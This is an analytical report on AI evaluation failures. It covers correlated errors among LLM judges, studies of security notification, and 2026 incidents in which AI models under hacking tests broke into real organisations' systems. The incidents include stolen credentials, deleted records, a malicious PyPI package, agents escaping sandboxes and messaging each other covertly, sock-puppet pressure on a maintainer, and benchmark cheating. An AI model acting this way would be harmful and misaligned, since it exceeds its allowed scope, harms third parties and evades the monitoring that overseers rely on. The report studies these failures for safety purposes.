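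Goel and colleagues saw a similar bias when nine models judged the written answers of 39 others. One of Alibaba's Qwen models, acting as judge, scored a smaller Qwen model at 71 per cent and Meta's Llama model at 67 per cent. On a multiple-choice version of the test with an answer key, the Llama model led by 51 to 41. Across the nine judges, models that made mistakes similar to the judge's received higher scores, even after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy. This correlation does not establish that similarity caused the higher scores.

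A panel of judges from several companies looks like a remedy. Its value depends on how strongly the judges' errors correlate, which a standard formula from survey statistics turns into a number of effective votes. For n judges with an average error correlation of ρ:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. One hundred people had labelled each question, and Kohli took their majority answer as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such case. When the panel was unanimous, it was wrong 9 per cent of the time, and overall it did no better than its best member.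 The human labellers also disagreed on some of the questions, so a few of these errors may be defensible readings.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) included newer models. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three competing companies, each picked the better of two responses 91 to 93 per cent of the time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

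| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine models from seven families (Kohli) | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Five small open models, two prompts each (Hossain and colleagues) | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT, Claude and Grok (Hossain and colleagues) | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Six frontier and five small open models (Hossain and colleagues) | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |

A higher number of effective votes does not guarantee better decisions. The panel of three frontier models had the fewest effective votes, but its majority was right 93.3 per cent of the time, against 91.5 per cent for the mixed panel of eleven. Adding weak judges can make a panel more independent, but it also adds mistakes. A low average correlation can also be misleading. Hossain and colleagues altered the answer key so that a vulnerable subgroup of judges were wrong together on more questions. The correlation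 among votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07, which would suggest a more independent panel, but the majority decisions became less reliable. They recommend checking any panel against a small set of examples with trusted answers, which would expose both problems.

A rough calculation shows how this could affect a search of old transcripts. Suppose two models each miss 8 per cent of the incidents in a set of records. If their misses are independent, both models will miss 0.6 per cent of the incidents. If their misses have a correlation of 0.56, the figure is about 4.8 per cent, so the second model catches fewer than half of the incidents the first one missed. The same problem arises when two laboratories search their own records with different companies' models and each is reassured by the other's finding no incidents.

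None of these experiments used transcripts of hacking tests. In most of them, models chose among fixed options, and the correlation between their errors may be quite different when they read hundreds of steps to find one bad action. Until someone measures that correlation, it is safer to use a second check that works differently from the first, such as a simple search of network logs for outside addresses or a person reading a random sample of transcripts.

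### Telling operators about Heartbleed

Finding a fault helps others only if they act when they hear about it. To test whether warnings lead to action, security researchers have warned some operators of vulnerable systems and delayed or withheld warnings to others.

Heartbleed, a bug in the web encryption software OpenSSL, gave researchers an unusually large sample. It let anyone on the internet read pieces of a server's memory, which could include passwords and encryption keys. Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues estimated in *The Matter of Heartbleed* (2014) that between 24 and 55 per cent of popular encrypted websites were vulnerable at first. Some companies learned of the bug before the public announcement on 7 April 2014. A Google employee found it, and Google patched its own servers on 21 March. The network companies CloudFlare and Akamai received private warnings.

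Within 48 hours of the announcement, every vulnerable site among the 500 most popular had installed a patch. Elsewhere, patching levelled off after about two weeks, and hundreds of thousands of servers and devices remained exposed.

Three weeks after the announcement, Durumeric and colleagues looked up the email contacts for the remaining servers, leaving out devices that their owners probably could not fix. They randomly divided the contacts into two groups. Contacts in the first group received an email on 28 April listing their vulnerable machines and linking to repair instructions. The second group received the same email nine days later and served as the comparison until then.

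After one day, 20.6 per cent of the first group had begun patching, compared with 10.8 per cent of the second. After eight days, the figures were 39.5 and 26.8 per cent. After the second group also received its email, both groups levelled out at around 57 per cent.

The warning therefore had an effect, but about two-thirds of the patching in the first group would probably have happened without it. Durumeric and colleagues also used a lenient measure, counting a contact as patching once it had fixed a single machine on its list. More than three-quarters of the first group never replied, but 59 per cent of those contacts had begun patching within three weeks, so the lack of a reply was a poor sign of inaction.

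Many repairs were incomplete. The bug could have leaked a site's encryption keys, so a careful operator had to install the patch and then use a new key to replace the site's certificate, the file that proves its identity. Of the popular sites still vulnerable two days after the announcement, 73 per cent installed the patch within a month, but only 10 per cent replaced the certificate. One in seven of the sites that replaced it reused the old key, so the replacement did not protect them.

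### Sender, detail and channel

Later trials tested what makes a warning effective. In *You've Got Vulnerability* (2016), Li, Durumeric and colleagues notified thousands of organisations and tracked their systems for several weeks alongside controls. They varied whether the message went directly to the network's listed contact or through a national computer emergency team, how much detail it gave, whether it linked to a website with more information, and whether it was in the recipient's own language. Detailed messages sent directly to the contact worked best, even though an official body might have given the warning more authority.

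Most recipients in the early trials still did nothing. One campaign that covered more than 44,000 vulnerable websites raised the repair rate only marginally compared with a control group. In *Didn't You Hear Me?*, Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues (2018) attributed the low rates mainly to messages that never reached an administrator. Stock and colleagues followed up with an experiment on more than 24,000 domains to find out why the effects were so small.

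Delivering a warning is only part of the difficulty. In *Effective Notification Campaigns on the Web*, Maass, Stöver and colleagues (2021) observed that recipients of earlier warnings had also distrusted the sender or thought the problem unimportant. They themselves studied a wrong setting, which is closer than Heartbleed to the open connection at Irregular, and found it on 12.7 per cent of 1.3 million websites.

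In *Tell Me You Fixed It*, Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019) studied a stronger measure, in which a network quarantines a vulnerable system until its owner repairs it. A testing contractor could similarly refuse to run a laboratory's next evaluation until the laboratory has confirmed its network settings.

### From thousands of websites to a few laboratories

Reaching the right person is largely not a problem when a warning has only a handful of recipients. Irregular already had working contacts at all four affected laboratories. Its warning was closer to coordinated disclosure, in which the finder of a security flaw talks to the parties who can fix it, than to a mass notification. The 2025 review *Vulnerability Disclosure or Notification?* traces the difficulties of security warnings to the huge growth in the number of vulnerable systems and people to contact, and frontier AI has not had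 that growth.

Staffing should also help laboratories respond to warnings. The largest websites responded quickly to Heartbleed, and they are a better guide to how a frontier laboratory would respond than the 39.5 per cent figure for late patchers, which covers only operators that had not reacted in the first three weeks. But the large websites had an exact description of the fault and a patch to install, and a laboratory with a wrong setting or a bad assumption may have neither.

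A larger difference between the trials and the laboratories' problem is that each Heartbleed email named the recipient's own vulnerable machines, whereas a laboratory that reads about a rival's failure has to work out for itself whether it is affected. The trials measured whether people repair a fault that someone has pointed out to them. They provide almost no evidence about whether people recognise their own fault in a description of someone else's. Irregular's private warning to its customers resembled the emails in this respect, unlike OpenAI's public account of its own incident.

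Researchers could also scan the internet every eight hours to see who had patched. Outsiders cannot scan a laboratory's sandboxes, so they cannot tell whether the laboratory has ignored a warning or quietly acted on it.

Nobody appears to have run a randomised trial of warnings among AI developers. A trial with four laboratories would have only two in each group, and a single news story would reach them all. More than a quarter of the Heartbleed comparison group began repairs without any email, which shows why a comparison group is needed. A laboratory that tightens its sandbox a week after a rival's disclosure may be responding to it, or may have already planned the work. A contractor could study responses to warnings by varying the detail in its routine notices about minor faults and recording how soon each customer confirms a check. It could repeat this over many notices without withholding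 an urgent warning from anyone.

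## Case report: one testing contractor, four laboratories

During the first seven months of 2026, AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google broke into the systems of real organisations while taking hacking tests that Irregular had built. The test machines could reach the internet, and nobody at Irregular or the laboratories noticed until late July, when Anthropic found the problem in its own records. Anthropic told Irregular, which told its other customers.

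### The fault

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises set in fictional companies. Anthropic and OpenAI both report that the models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access. The machines the models worked from did have internet access.

Irregular has described one scenario in detail. The instructions gave the model the name of a fictional company and the company's internal network addresses. A real organisation happened to own a web domain with the same name. Most models went to the internal addresses and stayed inside the simulation, but a few tried the real domain, which had poor security. Irregular stresses that nobody had instructed them to go there, but according to Anthropic, none of its prompts in these cases stated which systems were in scope.

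### What happened at each laboratory

Anthropic has published the most detail. In its first review, it examined 141,006 test runs and found that a Claude model had entered real systems in six of them, across three incidents. The earliest incident dated from April.

Four of the six runs used Claude Opus 4.7, and all four attacked the organisation with the matching name. They took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic called this the most serious impact it had found, and later added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

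In the fifth run, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package stayed online for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. In the sixth run, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped after concluding that the company was real.

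A seventh run, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, took place in January. Anthropic found it only in August, while collecting transcripts for an independent review by METR. The model broke into third parties' systems after it was unable to abort its task. Anthropic has studied the run less closely than the others but does not consider it more severe.

In a statement on 4 August, OpenAI (2026) described one affected website. OpenAI's model exploited a basic weakness, then found credentials and used them to operate the site. Irregular had found no effect beyond the site's own data, although its audit was still under way. OpenAI did not name the model or give the number of runs.

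The evidence on Meta's case comes from press reports, most of which rely on statements from the company's spokespeople. SiliconANGLE's *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 hacked an external organization during cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that Meta disclosed the breach without naming the model, which the news site The Information identified as Muse Spark 1.1. According to Reuters' *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026), Meta said the model had exploited a flaw in a third-party service in a similar way to other companies' models. EconoTimes dates the test to early July and adds that the model obtained some data and altered the database behind a website. Meta's security staff reviewed more than 10,000 records of the model's actions.

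A U.S. Senate (2026) letter to Meta, sent two days after the disclosure, based its description of the test on the same press coverage. It questioned Meta's sandboxing, monitoring and procedure for approving tests with reduced safeguards, even though the wrong setting was Irregular's. Meta later published a retrospective. In a headline in *This Week In AI Docs*, a newsletter on AI documentation, Ball (2026) complained that the retrospective devoted only fifteen words to the website the model had breached.

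Google's three incidents took place in May. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini model was looking for information held by a fictional company that shared its name with a real one, and used basic techniques to get into three companies' systems. Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, said her team had contacted all three.

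### Why nobody noticed

Irregular says the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations. Anthropic first counted six in 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 23,500. The figures are compatible, but the two companies counted different sets of runs. Irregular has not published its total number of simulations, so outsiders cannot calculate the number of incidents from its rate.

Events this rare are hard to find by sampling. Suppose a round of testing has 5,000 simulations and the true rate is exactly 1 in 10,000. The probability that the round contains at least one bad run is:

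1 − (1 − 0.0001)⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39

A reviewer who reads 100 randomly chosen transcripts has about a 1 per cent chance of seeing one. For a 95 per cent chance, the reviewer would need to read about 30,000.

Irregular's turnaround of 48 to 72 hours made this harder, because the models usually strayed only after hundreds of turns. On a 48-hour schedule, Anthropic's longest bad run, which lasted about 34 hours, would leave at most 14 hours to read the transcript and report. Reading all 5,000 transcripts in the example, at half an hour each, would take 2,500 hours of work. Dan Lahav, Irregular's chief executive, also cited time pressure when he discussed the error in November.

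The original incidents were probably rare because most runs gave the model a workable route inside the simulation, so the low rate does not show that the models were cautious. In two of Anthropic's incidents, Claude turned to the internet after it had trouble reaching its simulated target. Anthropic later built a test in which the only solution lay outside the permitted systems. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 per cent of runs, and two newer models did so in roughly 30 per cent.

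Short deadlines explain why reviewers missed a bad run in any one round of testing. They explain less well why nobody found the problem in the following months, when the old transcripts could still be searched. The known incidents date from January, April, May and early July, and Irregular has not revealed whether one setting stayed wrong throughout or its staff repeated the mistake. When Anthropic searched its own transcripts on 23 July, it found signs of internet access that day and had identified three incidents by the next. Searching for outside connections is much faster than reading transcripts at random, but nobody had thought it necessary.

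Anthropic tested a newer monitor, which looks for sabotage and reckless behaviour in a model's reasoning, on the transcripts of the incidents. The model's repeated claims that everything was simulated misled the monitor too, so it missed the Mythos 5 run.

Outside the laboratories, PyPI's security systems did detect the malicious package and automatically removed it, but nobody appears to have traced it to a laboratory's test. PyPI's staff learned where it had come from when Anthropic told them.

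### How the warning travelled

The search that exposed the fault began with a separate accident. On 21 July OpenAI reported that its models had escaped from one of its own test environments and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The table shows what followed.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since 21 July |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the Hugging Face breach | 0 |
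| 23 July | Anthropic begins its review and stops all its cyber evaluations | 2 |
| 24 July | Anthropic has identified three incidents | 3 |
| 27 July | Anthropic notifies Irregular and the affected organisations | 6 |
| 29 July | Irregular notifies OpenAI | 8 |
| 30 July | Anthropic publishes its findings | 9 |
| 4 August | OpenAI publishes its account of the Irregular incident | 14 |
| 5 August | Meta confirms its incident | 15 |
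| 18 September | Google confirms its incidents | 59 |

The warning went from Anthropic to its supplier, Irregular, and from Irregular to its other customers. Anthropic notified Irregular six days after OpenAI's disclosure, a period that included a weekend. Irregular notified OpenAI two days later. Irregular's spokesperson told Sabin that the company had notified all the relevant laboratories in late July, so Meta and Google must have heard at about the same time.

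OpenAI therefore learned of a second problem eight days after it published the first. Its disclosure prompted a competitor to search, the competitor found a fault at a supplier they shared, and the supplier then found that OpenAI's models were among those affected. OpenAI could not have planned on this when it published, but it gained information about its own systems by being open about a failure.

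These delays were short compared with the time before anyone searched the records. Anthropic's search came about three months after the April incidents and about six months after the January incident, which it missed. Perfect communication among the laboratories after 21 July would have saved a few days, while an earlier search could have saved months and, if Irregular had then closed the connection, prevented the later break-ins.

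The chain also depended heavily on Anthropic's search, without which the connection might have stayed open through further rounds of testing. OpenAI and Google heard about their models' actions from Irregular, and Meta probably did too. None of the three has claimed to have found the problem in its own records first.

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on the first day, before it knew how many incidents there were or whose environment was at fault. It needs those tests before it can release a model, but stopping them prevented further harm while the investigation continued. After hearing from Anthropic, Irregular disabled the affected evaluation and reviewed its logs. Lahav said Irregular fixed the error the same day, but he must mean the day it learned of the problem, because the models had by then been reaching the internet for months.

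### Whether the connection was meant to be closed

The companies mostly agree that the internet access was a mistake. OpenAI wrote that the tests were meant to be isolated. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Willison, 2026) quotes a Meta spokesperson who blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular". Irregular wrote in August that the access was unintentional, and Lahav said in November that the isolation controls had not been configured for these tests.

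Anthropic's July report referred to both a misconfiguration and a misunderstanding between the two companies. By 31 August, Anthropic mentioned only a misconfiguration inside a third party's environment, which places the fault more clearly with Irregular.

An unnamed source gave Sabin a different version, in which the laboratories and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, and each side had its own idea of how the tests would run. Sabin also reported that these evaluations typically have internet access. This version is consistent with Irregular's defence of internet access in realistic tests and its plan to document each test's set-up with its customers.

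The two versions call for different checks. If everyone wanted isolation and someone left a setting wrong, a quick test of the outgoing connection would have exposed the error. If Irregular's engineers believed the scenario needed the internet, they could have run the same test, seen a working connection and assumed it was correct. The error would then have been in the prompt, and someone would have had to compare the prompt with the machine to find it.

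All the named sources support the first version, but both could be partly true. A contractor that runs some scenarios with internet access and others without it can easily use the wrong setup if nobody has written down which one the customer expects. Outsiders cannot settle the question because Irregular and its customers have not published their agreed specifications.

### One failure or several

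In an August post, Irregular said the laboratories' later disclosures concerned the same underlying issue that Anthropic had reported on 30 July. It traced the issue to a single evaluation scenario and called the cases "not materially separate incidents". It gave the same explanation when Google's case became public in September.

Anthropic's findings are hard to reconcile with a single scenario. Its three original incidents came from three different fictional scenarios, and its September assessment counts four incidents. Irregular's statement is defensible if it covers only the disclosures made after Anthropic's, since OpenAI's and Google's incidents, like Anthropic's first, involved a fictional name that matched a real one. But then Irregular's explanation leaves out the PyPI upload and the scan of 9,000 targets, which also began in its environments.

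The open internet connection was the common cause, because closing it would have prevented all of Anthropic's incidents and, from what the other companies have disclosed, all of theirs. The matching name was one of several ways in which the open connection led to harm. A better check of fictional names would have protected the organisation with the matching domain, but it would not have prevented the attack involving the PyPI package, which did not depend on a name.

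The companies' own counts add up to nine incidents: four at Anthropic, three at Google, and one each at OpenAI and Meta. The number of victims may be lower, because Irregular says different models attacked the same domain. It may also be higher, because the PyPI package ran on 15 systems and Anthropic's January incident affected more than one third party.

Irregular's August account does not seem to cover all of these cases, even within its one scenario. It mentioned only one instance in which a model went to another site with a similar name. Google's model entered the systems of three companies, and presumably only one of them owned the matching domain. Irregular described its findings as ongoing, so its count may be incomplete.

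The case counts as one failure when the aim is to make future tests safer, because the runs share a cause and a repair, but each run should be counted separately when assessing the harm already done, since each may have affected a different organisation. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected to Irregular's wording in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over 'spin' in AI hacking postmortem*, arguing that a shared root cause does not turn several incidents into one.

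The models' conduct also complicates the count. Constantin argued that one badly configured environment shows a problem with managing suppliers, whereas four laboratories losing control of four models would show what models can do. The open connection explains why all four laboratories had the problem at once. It gave the models the opportunity to reach real systems, but their training affected what they did with that opportunity. Most runs in the same environments caused no harm, and the models that reached real systems behaved differently there. The Opus 4.7 runs continued after the model recognised that the target was real, while the research model stopped.

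Anthropic's later experiments suggest that this second cause deserves more attention than it first got. In July Anthropic had accepted the models' written reasoning as evidence that they believed they were in a simulation. It later reran Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript, editing the evidence to make it clearer that the internet was real. The model became more willing to acknowledge possible harm but still went ahead, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed. OpenAI and Irregular also attribute their cases to the models mistaking real systems for simulated ones. Neither has described a similar experiment, so the explanation remains untested for the other laboratories' models.

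### An account that outsiders could not check

Irregular published its post on a Friday in August, after the disclosures by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Security specialists were unimpressed. Woodward told The Record that the post contained "a lot of marketing spin" and that an outside reader could not falsify anything in it. The post did not include the total number of incidents, any dates, the names of the people responsible for the repairs, or a standard for judging whether those repairs had worked.

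Woodward noticed that Irregular had offered three explanations for the matching name: its staff overlooked the real domain, the domain was obscure, and new domains can appear after a test has been designed. The first two can both be true, since an obscure domain is easier to overlook. The third is a separate problem that needs a different remedy. Irregular promised to recheck names before every run, which helps if the domain was new. If the domain already existed and the original check missed it, the same check may miss it again. Irregular could show whether the domain was new by publishing the dates when it designed the test and when the domain was registered.

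He also criticised Irregular's assurance that it had no evidence of a breach of any customer's systems or data. Irregular's customers are the AI laboratories. The assurance may well be accurate, but it does not cover the organisations that the models attacked, which had never agreed to take part.

Irregular complained that existing tools cannot monitor this sort of test well. Justin Elze, chief technology officer of the security consultancy TrustedSec, objected that building such monitoring was essentially the job Irregular was supposed to be doing. Irregular is partly right, because a hacking test does fill its logs with attacks. But if the test is meant to be sealed, a connection to an address outside the simulation is suspicious whatever the model is doing.

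Some of The Record's own criticism went too far. It reported that the post contained nothing new, but the post included the incident rate and the turnaround times, which the laboratories had not disclosed. It also reported that Irregular had not said whether the affected third parties had been notified, but Irregular said twice in the post that they had.

Earlier the same month, AISI had reported an accident in its own testing. The Record cited that report as a better example because it named the models, counted the events and gave the times of detection. Irregular was in a harder position because its findings concerned several customers' unreleased models, and it had reason to let those customers speak first. It could still have published the total number of events without naming anyone. Irregular has promised a white paper on safer testing but had not announced a date as of early November.

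Anthropic's account is easier to check, at least in part. Anthropic agreed to give METR wide access to its records and staff. It also published the transcript of the PyPI incident, so outsiders can compare its interpretation with the model's steps. They have no equivalent material for the scenario that several laboratories shared.

### Google's seven weeks

Google confirmed its incidents on 18 September, after The Wall Street Journal reported them. This was 50 days after Anthropic's first publication and about seven weeks after Irregular notified the laboratories. According to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026), Google felt the hacks did not require public disclosure.

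That view is defensible. Irregular had closed the connection and told its customers, and three laboratories had already described the fault in public. Another announcement would not have repaired anything. Google's delay also does not show that its engineers responded slowly, because the private notice reached the company weeks before the public heard about the fault. Adkins said Google had worked with Irregular on changes to its testing, but did not say when.

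The delay left everyone else with incomplete information. Irregular wrote in August that it had waited for public comments from "all relevant customers", although Google had made none. Further down the same post, it referred more accurately to "some of the relevant parties". A reader who relied on the first phrase would have concluded that only three laboratories were involved. Four of the nine incidents now known, Google's three and Anthropic's fourth, became public only in September.

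Laboratories that did not use Irregular, and other contractors that build similar tests, had no private notice, but the public accounts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had already given them good reason to check their own settings. Google's case would have added evidence about how a different company's model behaves when it reaches a real system by mistake. Sabin reports that Gemini stopped as soon as it recognised that it had entered real companies' systems. This is limited reassurance, because Anthropic's research model had also stopped, yet it continued the attack in most of the new runs when Anthropic reran it from earlier points in the same transcript.

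## Case reports and benchmark audits: similar failures with separate causes

Irregular's open connection did not cause the other testing failures that summer, because none of those tests ran on Irregular's systems. OpenAI's own test environment failed in the first half of July 2026, and AISI had an accident in the last week of July. In August a security start-up reported that a Chinese model had looked up the answers to a test, much as US government testers had caught other models doing the year before.

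### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI confirmed in its technical report of 26 August that the models that broke into Hugging Face were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks in which a model has to find and exploit software flaws. The models also took private CyberGym files, which may be why Anthropic thought they were working on CyberGym.

OpenAI had switched off the cyber classifiers and limited the models' network access to Artifactory, its self-hosted package proxy. During the tests, models got past this isolation, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to look for solutions to their tasks. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells to customers, played a smaller part.

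OpenAI had several warnings before the break-in. In late May, agents reached the internet through Artifactory, and around the same time an internal team noticed an agent going online without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found the agents using Artifactory as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

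A week later the agents had overloaded Artifactory, and it crashed. On 5 July responders found that the agents had taken administrator control of it. They took the server offline, withdrew a credential shared by many test runs, blocked the vulnerable functions and built a replacement. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. Just after midnight on 8 July, models were on the internet again, and they later exploited further flaws in the same product.

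According to OpenAI, the leaders in charge of incident response did not know about the message board or see its significance. The responders had fixed the vulnerabilities in a compromised server, but someone studying the models' behaviour might also have asked why the models were attacking it and whether they would try again. OpenAI acknowledges that such behaviour does not always fit its usual categories of safety or security incident, which helps explain how several teams could each see part of the problem while the tests continued.

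Hugging Face detected the intrusion, began containing it and announced it on 16 July, before OpenAI knew its models were involved. OpenAI got in touch the next day as a customer, to ask about its own data. On 19 July an alert went off at OpenAI, but it concerned an attack on OpenAI's internal systems that played no part in the Hugging Face breach. On 20 July investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the files the models had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed it had already replaced two of the credentials.

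In its first public statement, OpenAI wrote that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. That is accurate but omits that the alert came six days after the break-in ended and eleven days after the models got back online. OpenAI had monitored models' reasoning mainly in its staff's everyday coding work and much less in research runs. It estimates that its current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. The estimate is plausible, but OpenAI made it after learning exactly what the monitor needed to find.

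The benchmark contributed too. ExploitGym's creators have said that some of its tasks may be impossible, and no model had solved 198 of the 898 in OpenAI's own tests. These tasks made up 22 per cent of the benchmark but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one:

(0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

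Agents were also more likely to join the message board the longer they worked. Hard tasks take longer, so we can't tell from the ratio how much of the effect comes from a task being impossible and how much comes from time. Either way, any other laboratory that runs the full benchmark gives its models the same 198 tasks.

### AISI's tests with an open connection

AISI's runs began on 25 July, four days after OpenAI's disclosure. AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare a new cyber range with an existing one. It deliberately gave the models internet access and left the developers' cyber classifiers off.

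According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several identities to pressure the maintainer. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The remaining five models took none in 44 runs. These figures do not give a reliable rate for each model, because the runs influenced one another. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had set up. Here, as earlier on OpenAI's Artifactory server, the testers had meant the runs to be separate,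 but the models found a way to exchange messages, so one agent's discovery could spread to the rest.

The sandbox held, and no agent tried to break out of it. AISI's technical report, which Willison quotes, leaves open how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people. AISI had not told the agents to avoid social engineering or limit their use of the internet, because it thought models with safety training did not need such instructions. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge within the rules. The prompt cannot fully explain the misbehaviour, since agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed.

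AISI found the problem on the morning of 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI ended every run within an hour. The agent had used Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub, the site that hosted the open-source project. AISI was not monitoring the evaluation itself as it ran, and its general monitoring might well have missed the agent if it had used an ordinary connection, because AISI had already permitted internet traffic.

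On 21 July, the day of OpenAI's disclosure, AISI reported that every model it had tested for cheating had tried to cheat. The models did not reliably admit it when asked, and AISI concluded that catching them would probably take robust monitoring. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives the rates over 475 runs per model: 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4, 11.4 per cent for GPT-5.5, 12.6 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.1 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7. Taking a forbidden shortcut in a test is much less serious than deceiving a stranger, but in both cases a model ignores the limits of its task.

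OpenAI's disclosure was relevant to AISI's plans because it described what models did once they were online, which bore on the risk of giving them internet access. AISI has since admitted it was slow to reassess that risk. The relevance could easily have been missed, because OpenAI's models had escaped from a closed environment through an unknown flaw, whereas AISI's environment was open by design and had no such barrier to repair. AISI called its settings common practice, which makes its decision easier to understand but also means that other evaluators had reason to question their own settings.

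Four days is a short time to reconsider a planned test based on preliminary findings. Anthropic had stopped its own cyber evaluations by then, but it did not publish its reasons until 30 July, after AISI's incident had ended.

### Kimi K3 and the answer key

In August, Frontier Security, a US start-up that sells model evaluations, described a test of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Frontier had built the test environment with Inspect, AISI's free software. The model was supposed to solve hacking challenges without outside help. Instead it checked which websites it could reach, found that GitHub was one of them, downloaded the benchmark's public files and read the answer in them.

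*A GitHub Misconfiguration Let Kimi K3 Cheat a Cybersecurity Benchmark* (Paganini, 2026) traces the fault to an allowlist, a list of the sites a sandbox may contact. Frontier had meant the list for package maintenance, and it included the main sources of Python and Debian software. The sandbox blocked most of the web, but the list also included GitHub, which held the answers.

Some news reports, such as The Standard's *Chinese startup Moonshot's AI model breaks out of testing environment, researchers say*, described this as an escape from an environment that AISI had developed. But Kimi K3 used a connection that the settings allowed, and it attacked nobody. *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* (Ticong, 2026) reports that AISI rejected Frontier's account as "inaccurate and irresponsible". AISI said that users have to configure Inspect themselves and that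 it publishes guidance for this. Frontier replied that it had never intended to allow internet access. Both statements could be true, because Frontier could have opened the connection by mistake. The fault would then lie in Frontier's settings, and other users of Inspect would have it only if they had chosen the same settings.

Yaron Singer, Frontier's chief executive, also argued that Kimi K3 seemed to lack the internal guardrails of other models, but the evidence for this is weak. Frontier's researchers warned that other strong models with similar access could probably find the same shortcut, and AISI had just caught every model it tested trying to cheat. These accounts include no comparison of Kimi K3 with American models in the same faulty sandbox, which Singer's claim would require.

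An inflated score can mislead people about how dangerous a model is. In a separate assessment by AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in an attack on a simulated company network. The most capable American models averaged 28.5, according to CAISI. A test that let Kimi K3 copy the answers could have hidden a gap of that size.

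### CAISI's search for cheating

CAISI had found the same behaviour in its own records in 2025. It built a tool that uses language models to read transcripts and ran it on old evaluations conducted for other purposes. Staff checked each case the tool flagged as successful cheating. CAISI found two kinds of cheating. In solution contamination, a model gets information it would not have in a realistic version of the task. In grader gaming, a model satisfies the automatic scoring without doing the work.

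| Benchmark | Number of tasks | Shortcut | Models that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 40 | Finding the flag or a walkthrough online | GPT-5 (three cases), o3 (one) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 498 | Reading a newer version of the code, with the bug already fixed | o3 (two tasks) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 498 | Writing code that passes the tests but does not fix the bug | o4-mini (five tasks) |
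| CVE-Bench, CAISI's version | 15 | Causing the required damage without the specified flaw | Opus 4, o3, o4-mini, o1 and GPT-4o |

The effect on scores depended on the benchmark. Five tasks out of 498 add only one percentage point to o4-mini's result. CVE-Bench has only 15 tasks, and several models found loopholes in the same ones. A model that passed three of them through loopholes would gain 20 percentage points.

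CAISI counts any solution that defeats the purpose of the test as cheating, whether or not the model broke a stated rule. This is sensible for checking whether a score is meaningful, but it is a poor measure of a model's honesty. For example, CAISI's Cybench instructions did not tell models to avoid online walkthroughs. AISI's definition covers actions outside a task's scope or against its rules, so the two bodies' figures are not directly comparable. CAISI also warns that its tool could have missed cases, so its counts may be too low.

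Failed attempts were much more common. On Cybench, every model in CAISI's records tried to guess the flag in at least one task. None guessed correctly, so scores alone would not have revealed these attempts.

### How a benchmark flaw reaches its users

SWE-bench Verified asks models to fix real bugs from the past, and its test environments included each project's version history. For some tasks that history ran past the date of the bug, so a model could see how programmers had fixed it. Every tester who downloaded those environments also received the fixes. CAISI's *Background* credits users of the benchmark with discovering the problem. When CAISI searched its own records, it found that Opus 4 had looked at later changes, but never at the official fix for the bug it was working on.

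The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* describes IQuest-Coder, a fairly small model that beat much larger ones on SWE-bench. The score had already attracted wide attention when an outside developer noticed that the test environment apparently contained the repository's full history, and that the model had been reading the solutions there.

A local setting affects only the evaluators who choose it, unlike a flaw in the downloaded files, which affects every user. CAISI ran SWE-bench Verified with internet access so that models could install the software they needed. The benchmark's documentation did not clearly specify a setting, and CAISI learned only later, from transcripts that other evaluators had published, that they ran it offline. Two laboratories can therefore report scores on the same benchmark after testing their models under different conditions.

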